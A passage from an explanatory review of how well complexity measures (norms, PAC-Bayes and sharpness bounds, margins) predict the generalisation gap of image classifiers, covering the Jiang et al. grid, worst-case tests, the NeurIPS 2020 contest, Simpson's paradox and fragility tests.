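| Width | 192, 384 or 768 channels per layer |
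| Batch size | 32, 64 or 128 images |
| Dropout (chance of switching off a unit during training) | 0, 0.25 or 0.5 |
| Optimiser | SGD with momentum, Adam or RMSProp |
| Learning rate | three values, different for each optimiser |
| Weight decay | none, weak or stronger |

The combinations give 3⁷ = 2,187 networks for CIFAR-10. Jiang and colleagues trained the full set five times, and once more on SVHN, a collection of photographed house-number digits, for a total of more than 10,000 networks.

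Each network was trained until its cross-entropy on the training set fell to 0.01, and the fewer than 5% that never reached that value were discarded. The rest classified more than 99% of their training images correctly, yet their generalisation gaps varied widely.

Jiang and colleagues matched the training loss across networks because some networks train faster than others. If all of them trained for the same number of epochs, or passes through the data, the faster ones would fit the training images more closely. Jiang and colleagues found that the training loss alone could then predict the gap very well, so a complexity measure could score highly just by reflecting how far training had progressed.

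Matching the loss removes most, but not all, of this effect. Constantly checking the loss on the whole training set would have taken too much computation, so the researchers estimated it from 100 random batches, and the actual losses vary slightly around 0.01. Ranking the networks by these small differences in loss alone gives a τ of 0.149, which is better than the 0.073 from ranking them by the size of their weights.

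The training errors are all below 1%, so a measure that ranks these networks well could be predicting either the generalisation gap or the test error.

### Changing one setting at a time

The overall τ covers nearly 2.4 million pairs of networks. Two thirds of these pairs differ in depth, and the deeper networks usually had the smaller gaps. Jiang and colleagues imagine a measure that detects depth perfectly and guesses at random between networks of equal depth. This measure would get an overall τ of 0.362 with no information about the other six settings.

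Their remedy is the granulated Kendall coefficient, Ψ. Take one setting, say dropout, and sort the networks into groups of three that differ in nothing else. There are 3⁶ = 729 such groups. Compute τ within each group and average the results:

ψ(dropout) = average of τ over the 729 groups.

Then do the same for the other settings and average again:

Ψ = (ψ₁ + ψ₂ + … + ψ₇) / 7.

The depth detector gets a high ψ for depth and roughly zero for everything else, so its Ψ is only 0.11.

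Ψ uses only the 15,309 pairs of networks that differ in exactly one setting, fewer than one in 150 of the pairs τ uses. A measure can order those pairs fairly well and still fail when several settings change together. For example, the Fisher–Rao norm, which combines the weights with the gradient of the loss, has a Ψ of 0.154 but an overall τ of only 0.078. The overall τ is probably more relevant to someone choosing between released networks, which differ in many ways at once. Ψ is better for finding out which changes a measure responds to.

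### How often each measure is wrong

The table shows the main results on CIFAR-10. A coin flip would have a disagreement rate of 50%.

| Measure | Overall τ | Disagreement rate | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | 77% | −0.434 |
| Distance from initialisation | −0.263 | 63% | −0.341 |
| Parameter norm | 0.073 | 46% | 0.052 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.293 | 35% | 0.360 |
| Depth alone (deeper ranked as simpler) | 0.362 | 32% | 0.11 |
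| Path norm | 0.373 | 31% | 0.311 |
| Sharpness bound | 0.400 | 30% | 0.398 |
| Magnitude-aware sharpness | 0.484 | 26% | 0.516 |
| Oracle: the true gap plus 2-point noise | 0.714 | 14% | 0.487 |

The spectral bound ranks the networks much worse than chance. Reversing its ranking would have given a better result than any sharpness measure in the table, but the theory gives no reason to reverse it.

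The PAC-Bayes bound ranks the networks clearly better than chance but slightly worse than depth alone, and the path norm is only barely better than depth. An overall τ of 0.3 or 0.4 in this pool is therefore weak evidence that a measure captures much about generalisation. The two measures still have some use, because they respond to settings other than depth.

The PAC-Bayes bound in the table measures the distance of the weights from zero. If it uses the distance from the initial weights instead, its τ drops from 0.293 to 0.064, a disagreement rate of 47%. The same change lowers the sharpness bound's τ from 0.400 to 0.282. These drops count against the argument that distance from initialisation is the better quantity because it doesn't grow with width. Weight decay might explain them, since it pulls the weights towards zero rather than towards their initial values. Jiang and colleagues checked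 this by looking only at networks trained without weight decay, and the distance still fell as the gap rose.

The sharpness bound is a variant of the PAC-Bayes bound that uses the worst perturbation instead of an average one. An algorithm searches for the change in the weights that raises the loss most, with each weight allowed to change by at most α. It then finds the largest α at which the training error stays at or below 10%. A worst-case perturbation does more damage than a typical random one, so the sharpness bound should always be higher, and therefore looser, than the PAC-Bayes bound, yet it orders more pairs correctly.

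The best measure in the table is magnitude-aware sharpness, which is not a bound. It limits the change in each weight to a fraction α′ of that weight's size, and ranks networks by 1/α′². It is close to the sharpness measure that Keskar and colleagues proposed in 2016. Jiang and colleagues also derived a full generalisation bound that contains α′, which has a τ of −0.158, or 58% disagreement. The bound's scores for depth and width are identical to those of a plain count of the weights. It contains a sum with one term for every weight, so the number of terms probably outweighs the effect of sharpness.

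Jiang and colleagues emphasise that magnitude-aware sharpness has a higher Ψ than the oracle, 0.516 against 0.487, but this oracle is a weak comparison. Its noise of 2 percentage points is several times the sampling error of a 10,000-image test set, and with 1-point noise its Ψ rises to 0.682. The 2-point oracle also has a much higher overall τ, calculated across the whole pool. On that measure, magnitude-aware sharpness is only slightly better than an oracle with 5-point noise, which scores 0.438.

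The variance of the gradients at the end of training, a measure from outside the norm and sharpness families, also did reasonably well, with a τ of 0.311 and a positive score for all seven settings. But it was less stable than the others and averaged 0.252 over the five runs.

### What the averages hide

The next table breaks Ψ down into its seven parts. The last row gives the scores for the usual rules of thumb that smaller batches, higher learning rates, and more dropout, depth, weight decay and width reduce the gap. The rule for optimisers ranks SGD with momentum first, then Adam, then RMSProp.

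| | Batch size | Dropout | Learning rate | Depth | Optimiser | Weight decay | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.26 | −0.76 | −0.67 | −0.91 | −0.13 | −0.07 | −0.24 |
| Distance from initialisation | −0.32 | −0.83 | −0.72 | 0.53 | −0.21 | −0.67 | −0.17 |
| Parameter norm | 0.24 | −0.52 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.12 | −0.17 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.53 | −0.08 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.56 | −0.09 |
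| Path norm | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Sharpness bound | 0.54 | −0.36 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| Magnitude-aware sharpness | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Rule of thumb | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.91 | −0.06 | 0.74 | 0.17 |

**Depth.** The spectral bound scores −0.908, so it ranks about 95% of these pairs in the wrong order. The bound multiplies one spectral norm per layer, so the product grows as the network goes from two blocks (7 layers) to eight (25 layers), even though the generalisation gap shrinks.

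Taking the root of the product, as described earlier, fixes this completely. For the bare product of spectral norms, the depth score changes from −0.909 to 0.909, no other column changes, and the overall τ rises from −0.559 to 0.102. The product of Frobenius norms improves even more. Its overall τ rises from −0.297 to 0.418, and its disagreement rate falls from 65% to 29%. In rooted form, it ranks the networks better than the path norm or the sharpness bound. So norm-based measures don't all fail here, and whether one ranks the networks badly or fairly well can depend on a choice that the theory leaves open.

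The root can't rescue the spectral norms, though. The product still scores −0.46 for batch size and −0.72 for both dropout and learning rate.

More dropout reduced the gap in about 98% of pairs, but it also increased most norms. Distance from initialisation ranks 92% of these pairs incorrectly, the sharpness bound 68%, and the PAC-Bayes bound 54%, which is close to chance. Of the seven measures in the table, only the path norm and magnitude-aware sharpness correlate with the gap in the right direction.

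Training every network to the same loss may partly explain why those with more dropout had larger norms. They generally took more steps to bring the loss down to 0.1, so their weights had longer to move. If every network had trained for the same number of steps, dropout might have increased the norms less, but the training losses would have differed. Jiang and colleagues suggest only that the randomness of dropout may at least partly cause the larger norms.

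**Learning rate, weight decay and batch size.** The PAC-Bayes bound does well on all three settings, getting 15% of pairs wrong for learning rate, 22% for weight decay and 24% for batch size. It could be useful for comparing learning rates on networks like these. Magnitude-aware sharpness matches the rules of thumb for learning rate and weight decay, even though its formula contains neither setting.

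The path norm has a positive score in every column, but most of its success comes from depth. For learning rate, it does little better than chance. Its average over the six settings other than depth is 0.21, compared with 0.33 for the PAC-Bayes bound and 0.46 for magnitude-aware sharpness. This reliance on depth explains why the path norm has a higher overall τ than the PAC-Bayes bound but a lower Ψ.

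It's hard to conclude much from the width and optimiser columns, where even the 2-point oracle scores below 0.4 because the gaps are so close together. Jiang and colleagues count every pair, including those whose gaps differ by less than the noise. In separate experiments by Dziugaite and colleagues, including such pairs generally raised the measured error. Some of the disagreement in these two columns is therefore probably due to noise in the gaps rather than the measures themselves.

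### Correlation and cause

A measure can correlate with the generalisation gap without affecting it. For example, changing the batch size might change a norm and also change the gap through a separate mechanism. The norm and the gap would then rise and fall together across the grid, but reducing the norm directly wouldn't help the network generalise.

Jiang and colleagues tried to separate these cases with a conditional mutual information test. For a random pair of networks, they calculate how much knowing which has the higher measure helps predict which has the larger gap, when the values of up to two settings are already known for both networks. A score of 0 means the measure adds no information, and 1 means it fully determines which gap is larger. The final score is the lowest over all choices of known settings, so a measure can't score highly just because it varies with depth.

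Magnitude-aware sharpness scores 0.054, the path norm 0.024, the PAC-Bayes bound 0.023 and the parameter norm 0.004, while the oracle with 2-point noise scores 0.164. All the real measures therefore add little once the guesser knows the most informative settings.

The test also ignores direction, so a measure that reliably orders networks wrongly counts as informative even though it is no use as a bound. The spectral bound measured from the initial weights puts 79% of pairs in the wrong order, yet it scores 0.056, slightly more than magnitude-aware sharpness. Much of the information in the spectral measures is about depth. The version measured from zero scores 0.219 when the guesser knows no settings and 0.081 when the guesser knows the depth.

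Dziugaite and colleagues object that fixing two settings leaves the other five free to influence both the measure and the gap. Fixing all seven wouldn't help, because every measure would then score zero. The objection seems right, and it means a positive score can't establish that a measure causes or explains generalisation. Jiang and colleagues also describe Ψ as only a small step towards finding causes.

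### How much depends on the set-up

The results barely change when the same grid is trained again. Over the five runs, the overall τ of magnitude-aware sharpness averaged 0.481 with a standard deviation of 0.003, and most other measures were about as stable. But repeating the runs only tests the effect of random seeds, and the results change much more when the data, the stopping point or the grid changes.

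On SVHN, the deeper network had the smaller gap in every comparison that changed only depth. This raises the overall τ of any measure that predicts smaller gaps for deeper networks. The τ of distance from initialisation rises from worse than chance (−0.263) on CIFAR-10 to better than chance (0.177) on SVHN, although its Ψ stays negative at −0.220. The path norm's τ rises to 0.563 and that of magnitude-aware sharpness to 0.568, but both are below the 0.624 that depth alone reaches.

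Stopping earlier changes which measure comes out best. Jiang and colleagues also report results for CIFAR-10 networks at a training loss of 0.1 instead of 0.01:

| Measure | τ at loss 0.01 | τ at loss 0.1 | Ψ at loss 0.01 | Ψ at loss 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.386 | −0.434 | −0.307 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.293 | 0.310 | 0.360 | 0.243 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.389 | 0.311 | 0.345 |
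| Sharpness bound | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.398 | 0.218 |
| Magnitude-aware sharpness | 0.484 | 0.361 | 0.516 | 0.256 |

At the higher loss, the path norm beats magnitude-aware sharpness on both scores. Sharpness measures therefore do better in the main experiment partly because its networks were trained almost to completion. The spectral bound ranks the networks backwards at both stopping points.

The results also depend on the choice of grid. Dziugaite and colleagues later trained similar networks with between two and six blocks and no dropout. On CIFAR-10, when only depth changed, none of the measures they tested did much better than a coin flip on average. In the grid of Jiang and colleagues, several measures score above 0.8 for depth. Two thirds of the networks in that grid use dropout, and its depths are further apart, so the two studies ranked different populations of networks.

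Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, trained every network for 100 epochs instead of stopping at a matched training loss. They focus on corrupted test images but also report Ψ for the ordinary gap on clean CIFAR-10 images. Their twelve sharpness-based measures, which include PAC-Bayes ones, have an average Ψ of −0.016 on Network-in-Network models, compared with about 0.20 for the twelve measures of this kind that Jiang and colleagues list for their main grid. This is a large drop for the family of measures that had looked most promising, but it can't be attributed to the stopping rule alone, because the two studies used different sets of measures and different grids.

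The Ψ values for the norms also moved closer to zero, though they still have the wrong sign. Averaged over the three architectures that Nakai and colleagues tested, Ψ is −0.06 for the product of spectral norms, compared with −0.48 in the original grid, and −0.13 for distance from initialisation, compared with −0.34.

None of the networks in the original experiment has skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. Most of the best image networks had them by then. Dziugaite and colleagues also left them out because it was unclear whether many of the bounds apply to networks that have them. Nakai and colleagues tested a network with skip connections, the 32-layer ResNetV2-32. The sharpness-based measures average a Ψ of 0.126 on it, which corresponds to ranking about 44% of pairs wrongly when only one setting changes.

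## Worst-case tests and the prediction contest

Dziugaite and colleagues argue against summing up a measure with an average such as Ψ, because an average can hide a complete failure. For example, a measure that orders nine kinds of comparison perfectly and gets a tenth wrong every time has an average disagreement rate of only 10%, but it does worse than a coin toss on the tenth kind. In their view, a theory of generalisation is only as strong as its worst prediction within the range of cases it is supposed to cover.

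### Scoring a measure by its worst environment

Here, an environment is a pair of training set-ups that differ in exactly one setting. For example, both set-ups might use 25,000 CIFAR-10 images and the same width and learning rate, but one network has three blocks of layers and the other has four. With ten random seeds for each set-up, an environment contains 100 pairs of networks. A measure's sign-error is its disagreement rate over those pairs, and its robust sign-error is its highest sign-error in any environment.

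The experiment used five depths, five widths, five learning rates, four training-set sizes (from 6,250 to 50,000 images) and two datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. That makes 1,000 set-ups and 10,000 training runs, of which 300 failed to fit their training data. Counting each comparison in both directions gives 16,000 environments and 1.6 million pairs. Dziugaite and colleagues tested 24 measures, most of them closely related to those in the 2019 grid, and rescaled each for the number of training images.

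After discarding the pairs that are too close to rank, they weight the rest by how certain their order is. They also drop any environment left with the equivalent of fewer than 12 pairs, because a few noisy comparisons could produce an extreme failure by chance.

All 24 measures had a robust sign-error of 100%, meaning that each one predicted the wrong order for every seed in at least one environment.

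This is a harsh test, since one bad environment among thousands is enough to fail it. It also gives every measure the same score, so it can't separate good measures from bad ones. The result also depends on how finely the comparisons are divided. Dziugaite and colleagues tried a coarser division, with a single environment for each change, such as going from two blocks to three, regardless of the other settings. The worst sign-error then fell well below 100% for some measures, including the path norm divided by the margin and a PAC-Bayes measure based on how much noise a network tolerates when the noise is proportional to each weight.

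They treat the 100% as a reason to look for where each measure fails:

- **Training-set size.** Most measures correctly fell as the training set grew. The product of Frobenius norms sometimes rose, mostly in shallow, narrow networks, which is the kind of failure that Nagarajan and Kolter had found.
- **Learning rate.** Norm-based measures did better than the others. In the 2019 grid, the spectral bound and distance from initialisation had ranked most of these pairs backwards. The later networks had no dropout or weight decay and all used the same optimiser, which may be why.
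- **Depth.** Many measures failed in most environments. The PAC-Bayes measure with proportional noise did well when depth went from three blocks to four, but failed completely from four to five. Nearly all of its failures came from CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted badly.
- **Width.** Every measure had a robust sign-error close to 100%, though few environments were left after the noise filter.

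The measures did much better on SVHN alone. Every measure still failed completely in at least one environment, but many had a sign-error close to zero in 90% of environments. The path norm ordered every depth comparison correctly. The PAC-Bayes bound that measures distance from zero had a sign-error above 1% in only ten depth environments, all of them with very wide networks trained on 6,250 images at low learning rates. Its sign-error also exceeded 1% in 16 width environments, all with two-block networks trained at high learning rates on fewer than 50,000 images.

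This PAC-Bayes bound ranks small convolutional networks quite reliably when they classify house numbers (SVHN), apart from a few identifiable combinations of settings. An average over both datasets would have hidden both the success and the failures. But someone with a new dataset cannot know in advance whether it will behave like SVHN or like CIFAR-10.

### A contest to predict the gap

A contest in the same year let anyone propose a complexity measure (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020, *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*). Contestants submitted code to compute their measure, and the organisers ran it on networks the contestants had never seen.

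The contest had eight tasks, each with its own collection of image classifiers. Contestants could download the networks for two tasks, scores on two more determined a public leaderboard, and scores on the last four determined the winner. None of the networks had skip connections, and all were trained until they fitted their training images almost perfectly. Even so, two networks with the same architecture and regularisation could differ by up to 20 points in test accuracy, depending on the optimiser, learning rate and batch size.

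The organisers ranked the entries by conditional mutual information, the score from the 2019 experiment for how much a measure adds when some of the training settings are already known. They averaged it over tasks, and contestants usually quote it multiplied by 100. The number is hard to interpret, but there is a rough translation. If both orders are equally common and the measure reverses a share e of the pairs, its score is

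100 × (1 − H(e)), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

Disagreement rates of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% then give scores of about 3, 12, 28 and 53. Rates of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% give the same four scores, because the score does not depend on direction.

Natekar and Sharma (2020), in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, report how several older measures score on the two downloadable tasks:

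| Measure | CIFAR-10 task | SVHN task |
|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Product of spectral norms over margin | 1.54 | 5.13 |
| Product of Frobenius norms over margin | 2.84 | 4.92 |
| Sharpness | 1.77 | 15.85 |

These scores are low. By the rough translation, the two norm products reverse about 37% of pairs on SVHN, or 63% if they rank the networks backwards, as the spectral product did in the 2019 grid. Sharpness reverses about 27% on SVHN, but on CIFAR-10 none of the four measures reverses much less than 40%. The VC dimension must score zero on SVHN because the architectures there differ only in depth, so it adds no information once the depth is known. None of these baselines is a PAC-Bayes bound, though sharpness comes closest.

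Natekar and Sharma won the contest with a measure that ignores the size of the weights. It multiplies two quantities. One is the Davies–Bouldin index, which describes how well a layer's internal representations separate the classes. For classes i and j, it takes

(Sᵢ + Sⱼ) / Mᵢⱼ,

where Sᵢ is the typical distance of class i's images from their centre and Mᵢⱼ is the distance between the two centres. If both classes have a spread of 2 and their centres are 10 apart, the ratio is 0.4. Moving the centres to within 5 of each other doubles it. They averaged such ratios over the classes and used the network's first layer, since later layers are harder to compare across architectures.

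The other quantity is the error on blended images. To measure it, they average two training images from the same class, pixel by pixel, and check whether the network still recognises the class. This is a variant of mixup, a training method that blends images from any classes. A network that has memorised its training images is more likely to fail on the blends. They also entered a measure based on margins, here the approximate distance from a blended image to the point where the network would change its answer.

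| Task | Images | Clustering × blended error | Margin on blends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CIFAR-10 | 0.00 | 1.11 |
| 2 | SVHN | 32.05 | 47.33 |
| 4 | CINIC-10, with batch normalisation | 31.79 | 43.22 |
| 5 | CINIC-10, without it | 15.92 | 34.57 |
| 6 | Oxford Flowers | 43.99 | 11.46 |
| 7 | Oxford Pets | 12.59 | 21.98 |
| 8 | Fashion-MNIST | 9.24 | 1.48 |
| 9 | CIFAR-10, with data augmentation | 25.86 | 20.78 |

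On tasks 6 to 9, which decided the contest, the winning measure averages 22.9 and the margin measure 13.9. Most of that lead comes from the flower photographs. Without them, the averages are 15.9 and 14.7. The margin measure scores higher on five of the eight tasks (there was no task 3), and the winning measure scored zero on the first CIFAR-10 task. The winning measure clearly beats the older measures on SVHN, but its scores vary too much between tasks for it to be reliable on a new collection of networks.

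Neither measure comes with a proof. Blending training images creates something like a small artificial test set, which is probably why it works. It predicts which networks will fail on new images by finding ones that already fail on slightly new images, so its success gives little support to any theory about the size of weights.

### Right in each group, wrong in the pool

Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, re-examined the 150 networks from the two downloadable tasks, grouping them by depth. They compared two numbers, each averaged over a network's layers. The first is the logarithm of the squared spectral norm, which describes the scale of the weights. The second, α, describes the shape of the histogram of eigenvalues λ of WᵀW, where W is a weight matrix. They estimate α by fitting the upper part of this histogram with a curve proportional to λ^(−α).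 A smaller α means a heavier tail, so very large eigenvalues are more common.

Generalisation bounds suggest that better networks should have smaller norms. Martin and Mahoney's own theory, heavy-tailed self-regularisation, says they should have a smaller α. On the SVHN task, the spectral norm rose with test accuracy within each depth, the opposite of what the bounds suggest, but fell with test accuracy when they pooled all the depths. With α it was the other way round, as it followed their theory at each depth and contradicted it in the pool. (They used test accuracy instead of the gap, but with training errors this low the order is nearly the same.)

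Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox: a trend that holds in every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Nine invented networks show how it happens:

| Depth | Measure | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 layers | 7, 8, 9 | 12, 11, 10 |
| 9 layers | 4, 5, 6 | 9, 8, 7 |
| 12 layers | 1, 2, 3 | 6, 5, 4 |

At each depth, the network with the higher measure has the smaller gap. All nine pairs of equal depth are therefore reversed, and τ is −1 in every group. But a shallower network always has both a higher measure and a larger gap than a deeper one, so the 27 pairs of unequal depth all agree. In the pool,

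τ = (27 − 9)/36 = 0.5,

a disagreement rate of only 25%. If we subtract each value of the measure from 10, everything flips. The new measure is perfect at every depth and wrong for 75% of pairs in the pool.

Which of the two measures is better depends on what one is choosing. The measure in the table would work well for choosing between depths but, despite its respectable τ, would mislead every time for tuning the dropout of a nine-layer network.

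In the SVHN task, as in the 2019 grid, about two thirds of the possible pairs differ in depth, so depth can easily dominate a pooled score. Conditional mutual information controls for depth but ignores whether a measure rises or falls with the generalisation gap. It would therefore give the measure in the table the maximum score at every depth, and neither it nor the pooled score would reveal the reversal on its own.

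The paradox doesn't appear in every case. On the CIFAR-10 task, the spectral norm rose with test accuracy both within the groups and when they were pooled, which contradicts the bounds. Some of the trends within groups were also weak.

Martin and Mahoney suggest that scale helps track large architectural changes, while shape helps track finer changes in training. An earlier metric of theirs combined the two by multiplying each layer's α by the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue and summing over layers. It did well in a survey of released networks, and on the SVHN task it removes the paradox. This fits their explanation, but it is weak support for α itself, because they introduced the plain average of α after a preliminary look at these same networks.

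### Margins measured inside the data

The contest networks have since become a standard benchmark, and Mouton used them in 2024 to retest measures based on margins. A margin here is the shortest distance from an example to the decision boundary, where the network's prediction changes to another class. Researchers can measure it in the input image, in the representations of a hidden layer, or in the output scores.

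Mouton found that in many cases networks with larger margins don't generalise better, contrary to the usual expectation, and that margins in the input image are generally poor predictors of generalisation. This is partly because different kinds of noise in the training data can affect margins very differently. Mislabelled images, for example, have very small margins.

Input margins also have a problem because a change too small for a person to see can often fool an image classifier. The nearest point on the decision boundary may therefore be an image unlike anything in the data. To address this, Mouton searches for the boundary only along the dataset's principal components, the directions in which the images vary most. The resulting measure, called the constrained margin, generally predicted generalisation better than every other margin measure, and it outperformed other recent complexity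 measures on the contest benchmark.

The improvement came from restricting the search to changes that resemble real variation between images. The contest winners did roughly the same by blending images of the same class. The evidence covers only small images and networks of 2 to 12 layers, because Mouton lacked the computing power to include larger architectures.

### Corrupted test images

A measure that ranks networks correctly on clean test images might still rank them wrongly when the images are blurred or noisy. Nakai and colleagues tested this in February 2026 with 40 measures and three architectures: a three-layer convolutional network, Network-in-Network and ResNetV2-32. They trained the networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and tested them on degraded copies of the CIFAR-10 test set. This is a form of covariate shift, a change in the inputs but not in the task. For Network-in-Network,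 they planned 2,160 networks, with five random seeds for each of 432 combinations of settings.

The table gives Ψ averaged over the three architectures. For corrupted images, the gap is the training accuracy minus the accuracy on those images.

| Measure | Ψ, clean images | Ψ, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| PAC-Bayes bound | −0.150 | −0.138 |
| Product of spectral norms | −0.060 | −0.077 |
| Distance from initialisation | −0.130 | 0.001 |
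| Inverse margin | 0.051 | 0.190 |
| Input-gradient norm | −0.032 | 0.175 |
| Sharpness | 0.125 | 0.190 |
| Adaptive sharpness | 0.194 | 0.143 |
| Sharpness × distance from initialisation | 0.153 | 0.208 |

Adaptive sharpness, which takes the worst result over several sizes of perturbation, has the highest Ψ of all 40 measures on clean images. Sharpness multiplied by distance from initialisation has the highest Ψ on corrupted images. Both still misrank about 40% of pairs of networks that differ in one setting. The input-gradient norm, which measures how much the loss changes when the image changes slightly, is useless on clean images but does fairly well on corrupted ones, which makes sense because a corruption is a change in the image.

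The PAC-Bayes bound does worse than chance in both columns, whereas it had a Ψ of 0.360 in the 2019 grid. Part of the difference may be that Nakai and colleagues use a fixed amount of noise in their formula, while the 2019 version used the largest amount each network could tolerate. With fixed noise, the size of the weights can easily dominate the bound. One of their PAC-Bayes variants has the same scores as the plain weight norm to four decimal places, so it presumably ranks the networks the same way. These results therefore count against this version of the bound more than against PAC-Bayes measures in general.

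The averages combine very different results across architectures. On Network-in-Network, the inverse margin reaches a Ψ of 0.436 for corrupted images, which means it ranks about 28% of pairs wrongly. Its average Ψ on the other two architectures must therefore be below 0.07. Results also depend on which setting differs between the models. On corrupted images, many measures had average sign-errors near or above 50% for Network-in-Network models that differed in learning rate, but much lower ones for models that differed in weight decay.

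Nakai and colleagues also used each measure to choose one network from each of 26 sets of candidates. They then calculated how far the chosen network's gap on altered images was from the smallest in the set, on a scale from 0 (the best candidate) to 1 (the worst). The average score was 0.132 for sharpness multiplied by distance from initialisation, 0.135 for the input-gradient norm and 0.144 for plain sharpness, compared with 0.394 for a random choice.

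Picking the network with the highest accuracy on held-out clean images averaged 0.178. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so it isn't clear that any of the measures beats this simple method. The comparison also includes only networks with a training loss of at most 0.01, a limit Nakai and colleagues did not set in advance. Because the target was a small gap, a measure could also score well by selecting a network with low accuracy on both the training images and the altered ones.

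## Stress tests, and whether two measures do better than one

Nakai and colleagues stress-tested complexity measures by changing the test images. *Revisiting Generalization Measures Beyond IID* (2026) finds that such shifts substantially change how well many measures predict generalisation, while a few stay comparatively stable. Zhang and Louis mostly change the training instead. They alter one setting that hardly affects the test error and check how much the measure changes. A measure that captures why networks generalise should hardly change either. They call measures that fail this test fragile.

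### One change to the training recipe

Zhang and Louis trained a ResNet-50 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, using between 100 and 50,000 images. They then changed only the optimiser or the learning rate. The test error stayed similar, but the path norm did not:

| Optimiser | Learning rate | Path norm | Trend as the training set grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 0.01 | starts near 10⁵ | falls steadily |
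| Adam | 0.01 | near 10⁻¹ | goes both up and down |
| Adam | 0.001 | 10⁵ to 10⁶ | falls by four orders of magnitude |

At the smallest training sets, switching from SGD to Adam lowers the path norm by a factor of about a million, and cutting Adam's learning rate to a tenth raises it again. The path norm divided by the margin shows the same pattern.

Swings of this size can spoil a ranking that mixes training recipes. Suppose ten networks trained with SGD and ten trained with Adam cover the same range of gaps, and the path norm orders each group perfectly. If every SGD network has a higher path norm than every Adam network, the path norm puts about half of the 100 mixed pairs in the wrong order. That is about 50 of the 190 pairs in the pool, a disagreement rate of about 26% due entirely to the optimiser.

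Training choices affect other measures besides the path norm. For DenseNet-121, another image network, the distance from initialisation falls and then rises with more data under Adam, but falls steadily under SGD. Raising Adam's learning rate makes two variants of the PAC-Bayes bound swap places. Only the number of weights is completely unaffected, since it doesn't depend on training.

Zhang and Louis suggest an explanation from linear regression, where the mathematics is manageable. When there are more weights than examples, many sets of weights fit the data, and the optimiser determines which one training finds. Suppose training finds the set with the smallest ℓₚ norm, (Σ|wᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), with p between 1 and 2, and we measure the ℓᵣ norm of that solution. In earlier work they showed that, as the training set grows, this ℓᵣ norm keeps changing in one direction if r < 2(p − 1) but levels off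 if r > 2(p − 1). With r = 1.5, for example, it keeps changing when p = 2 and levels off when p = 1.5. The same norm can therefore follow different trends when different optimisers lead to different solutions. Something similar may happen in a ResNet-50, but so far this is only an analogy.

### Drift after the training error reaches zero

Training often continues after a network has classified every training image correctly. The test error usually changes little from then on, so a measure should change little too.

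With SGD, the ResNet-50 reached 100% training accuracy after about 27 epochs. Its path norm was around 500 by then and declined slowly afterwards. With Adam at the same learning rate, the network took about 114 epochs to reach 100%. Its path norm climbed from about 0.01 to 1 and was still rising after that point. The parameter norm, the distance from initialisation and several PAC-Bayes measures also kept growing under Adam but stayed roughly level under SGD. The inverse margin settled under both optimisers.

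The likely cause is that class scores keep growing under cross-entropy, which Adam seems to amplify. Training every network to the same loss, as Jiang and colleagues did, limits this growth, but people who release networks don't all stop training at the same loss.

### Larger weights with identical predictions

In a network with suitable normalisation layers, multiplying all the weights by a constant c doesn't change the output. It does divide the gradient by c. To move the enlarged weights by c times the original step, the learning rate has to be c² times as large, because

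c² × (1/c) = c.

Zhang and Louis use this to prove that a training run with a fixed learning rate and weight decay computes the same function at every step as a second run in which the learning rate grows exponentially and the weight decay varies over time. After t steps, the second run's weights are the original weights multiplied by α⁻ᵗ, where α is a constant slightly below 1. If the second run's weights grow by an extra 0.02% per step, for example, they are 7.4 times as large as the original weights after 10,000 steps, and their squared norm is 55 times as large.

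In a test on a fully connected network trained on MNIST, the path norm and the PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude as the growth rate increased, while the test error stayed close to 10%.

This test goes further than the argument about rescaling layers by hand, because training itself produces the inflated weights. But hardly anyone trains with such a schedule. Merging batch normalisation into the neighbouring weights, as Jiang and colleagues did, should also cancel the inflation. The test therefore counts mainly against measures computed on the raw weights.

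### An instability score

For a broader comparison, Zhang and Louis trained Network-in-Network, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with seven learning rates, two optimisers, two stopping rules and eight random seeds. For each architecture and dataset, they take all pairs of networks r and s whose test errors differ by at most one percentage point. The instability of a measure C is

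median of |ln C(r) − ln C(s)|.

Raising e to this power gives the factor by which the measure typically differs between two networks that are about equally good. The table shows medians over the six combinations of architecture and dataset.

| Measure | Instability | Typical factor |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 0 | 1 |
| PAC-Bayes bound with noise proportional to each weight | 0.08 | 1.1 |
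| Inverse margin | 0.21 | 1.2 |
| PAC-Bayes bound with equal noise | 0.52 | 1.7 |
| Parameter norm | 0.90 | 2.4 |
| Path norm | 1.07 | 2.9 |
| Distance from initialisation | 1.41 | 4.1 |
| Product of spectral norms | 65 | about 10²⁸ |

A second version of the score subtracts the variation between random seeds. The large values remain, so the training settings cause most of the instability.

The path norm typically differs by a factor of about three here, so the million-fold jump on Fashion-MNIST is extreme. On CIFAR-10 with Network-in-Network, the factor is only 1.3.

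The very high instability score for the product of spectral norms is also somewhat misleading. Squaring a measure doubles its instability without changing how it ranks networks, and multiplying norms across many layers has a similar effect. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the product scores 53.8. The network has roughly 50 layers, and using the 50th root of the product instead would reduce the score to about 1.1, close to the path norm's 1.0.

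A low score doesn't show that a measure ranks networks well, either. The number of weights gets a perfect score, and Zhang and Louis stress that stability is necessary but not sufficient. The number of weights may also dominate the value of the PAC-Bayes bound with proportional noise and so make it stable, as it probably dominated the related sharpness bound in the 2019 grid.

### Steadier, but insensitive to the data

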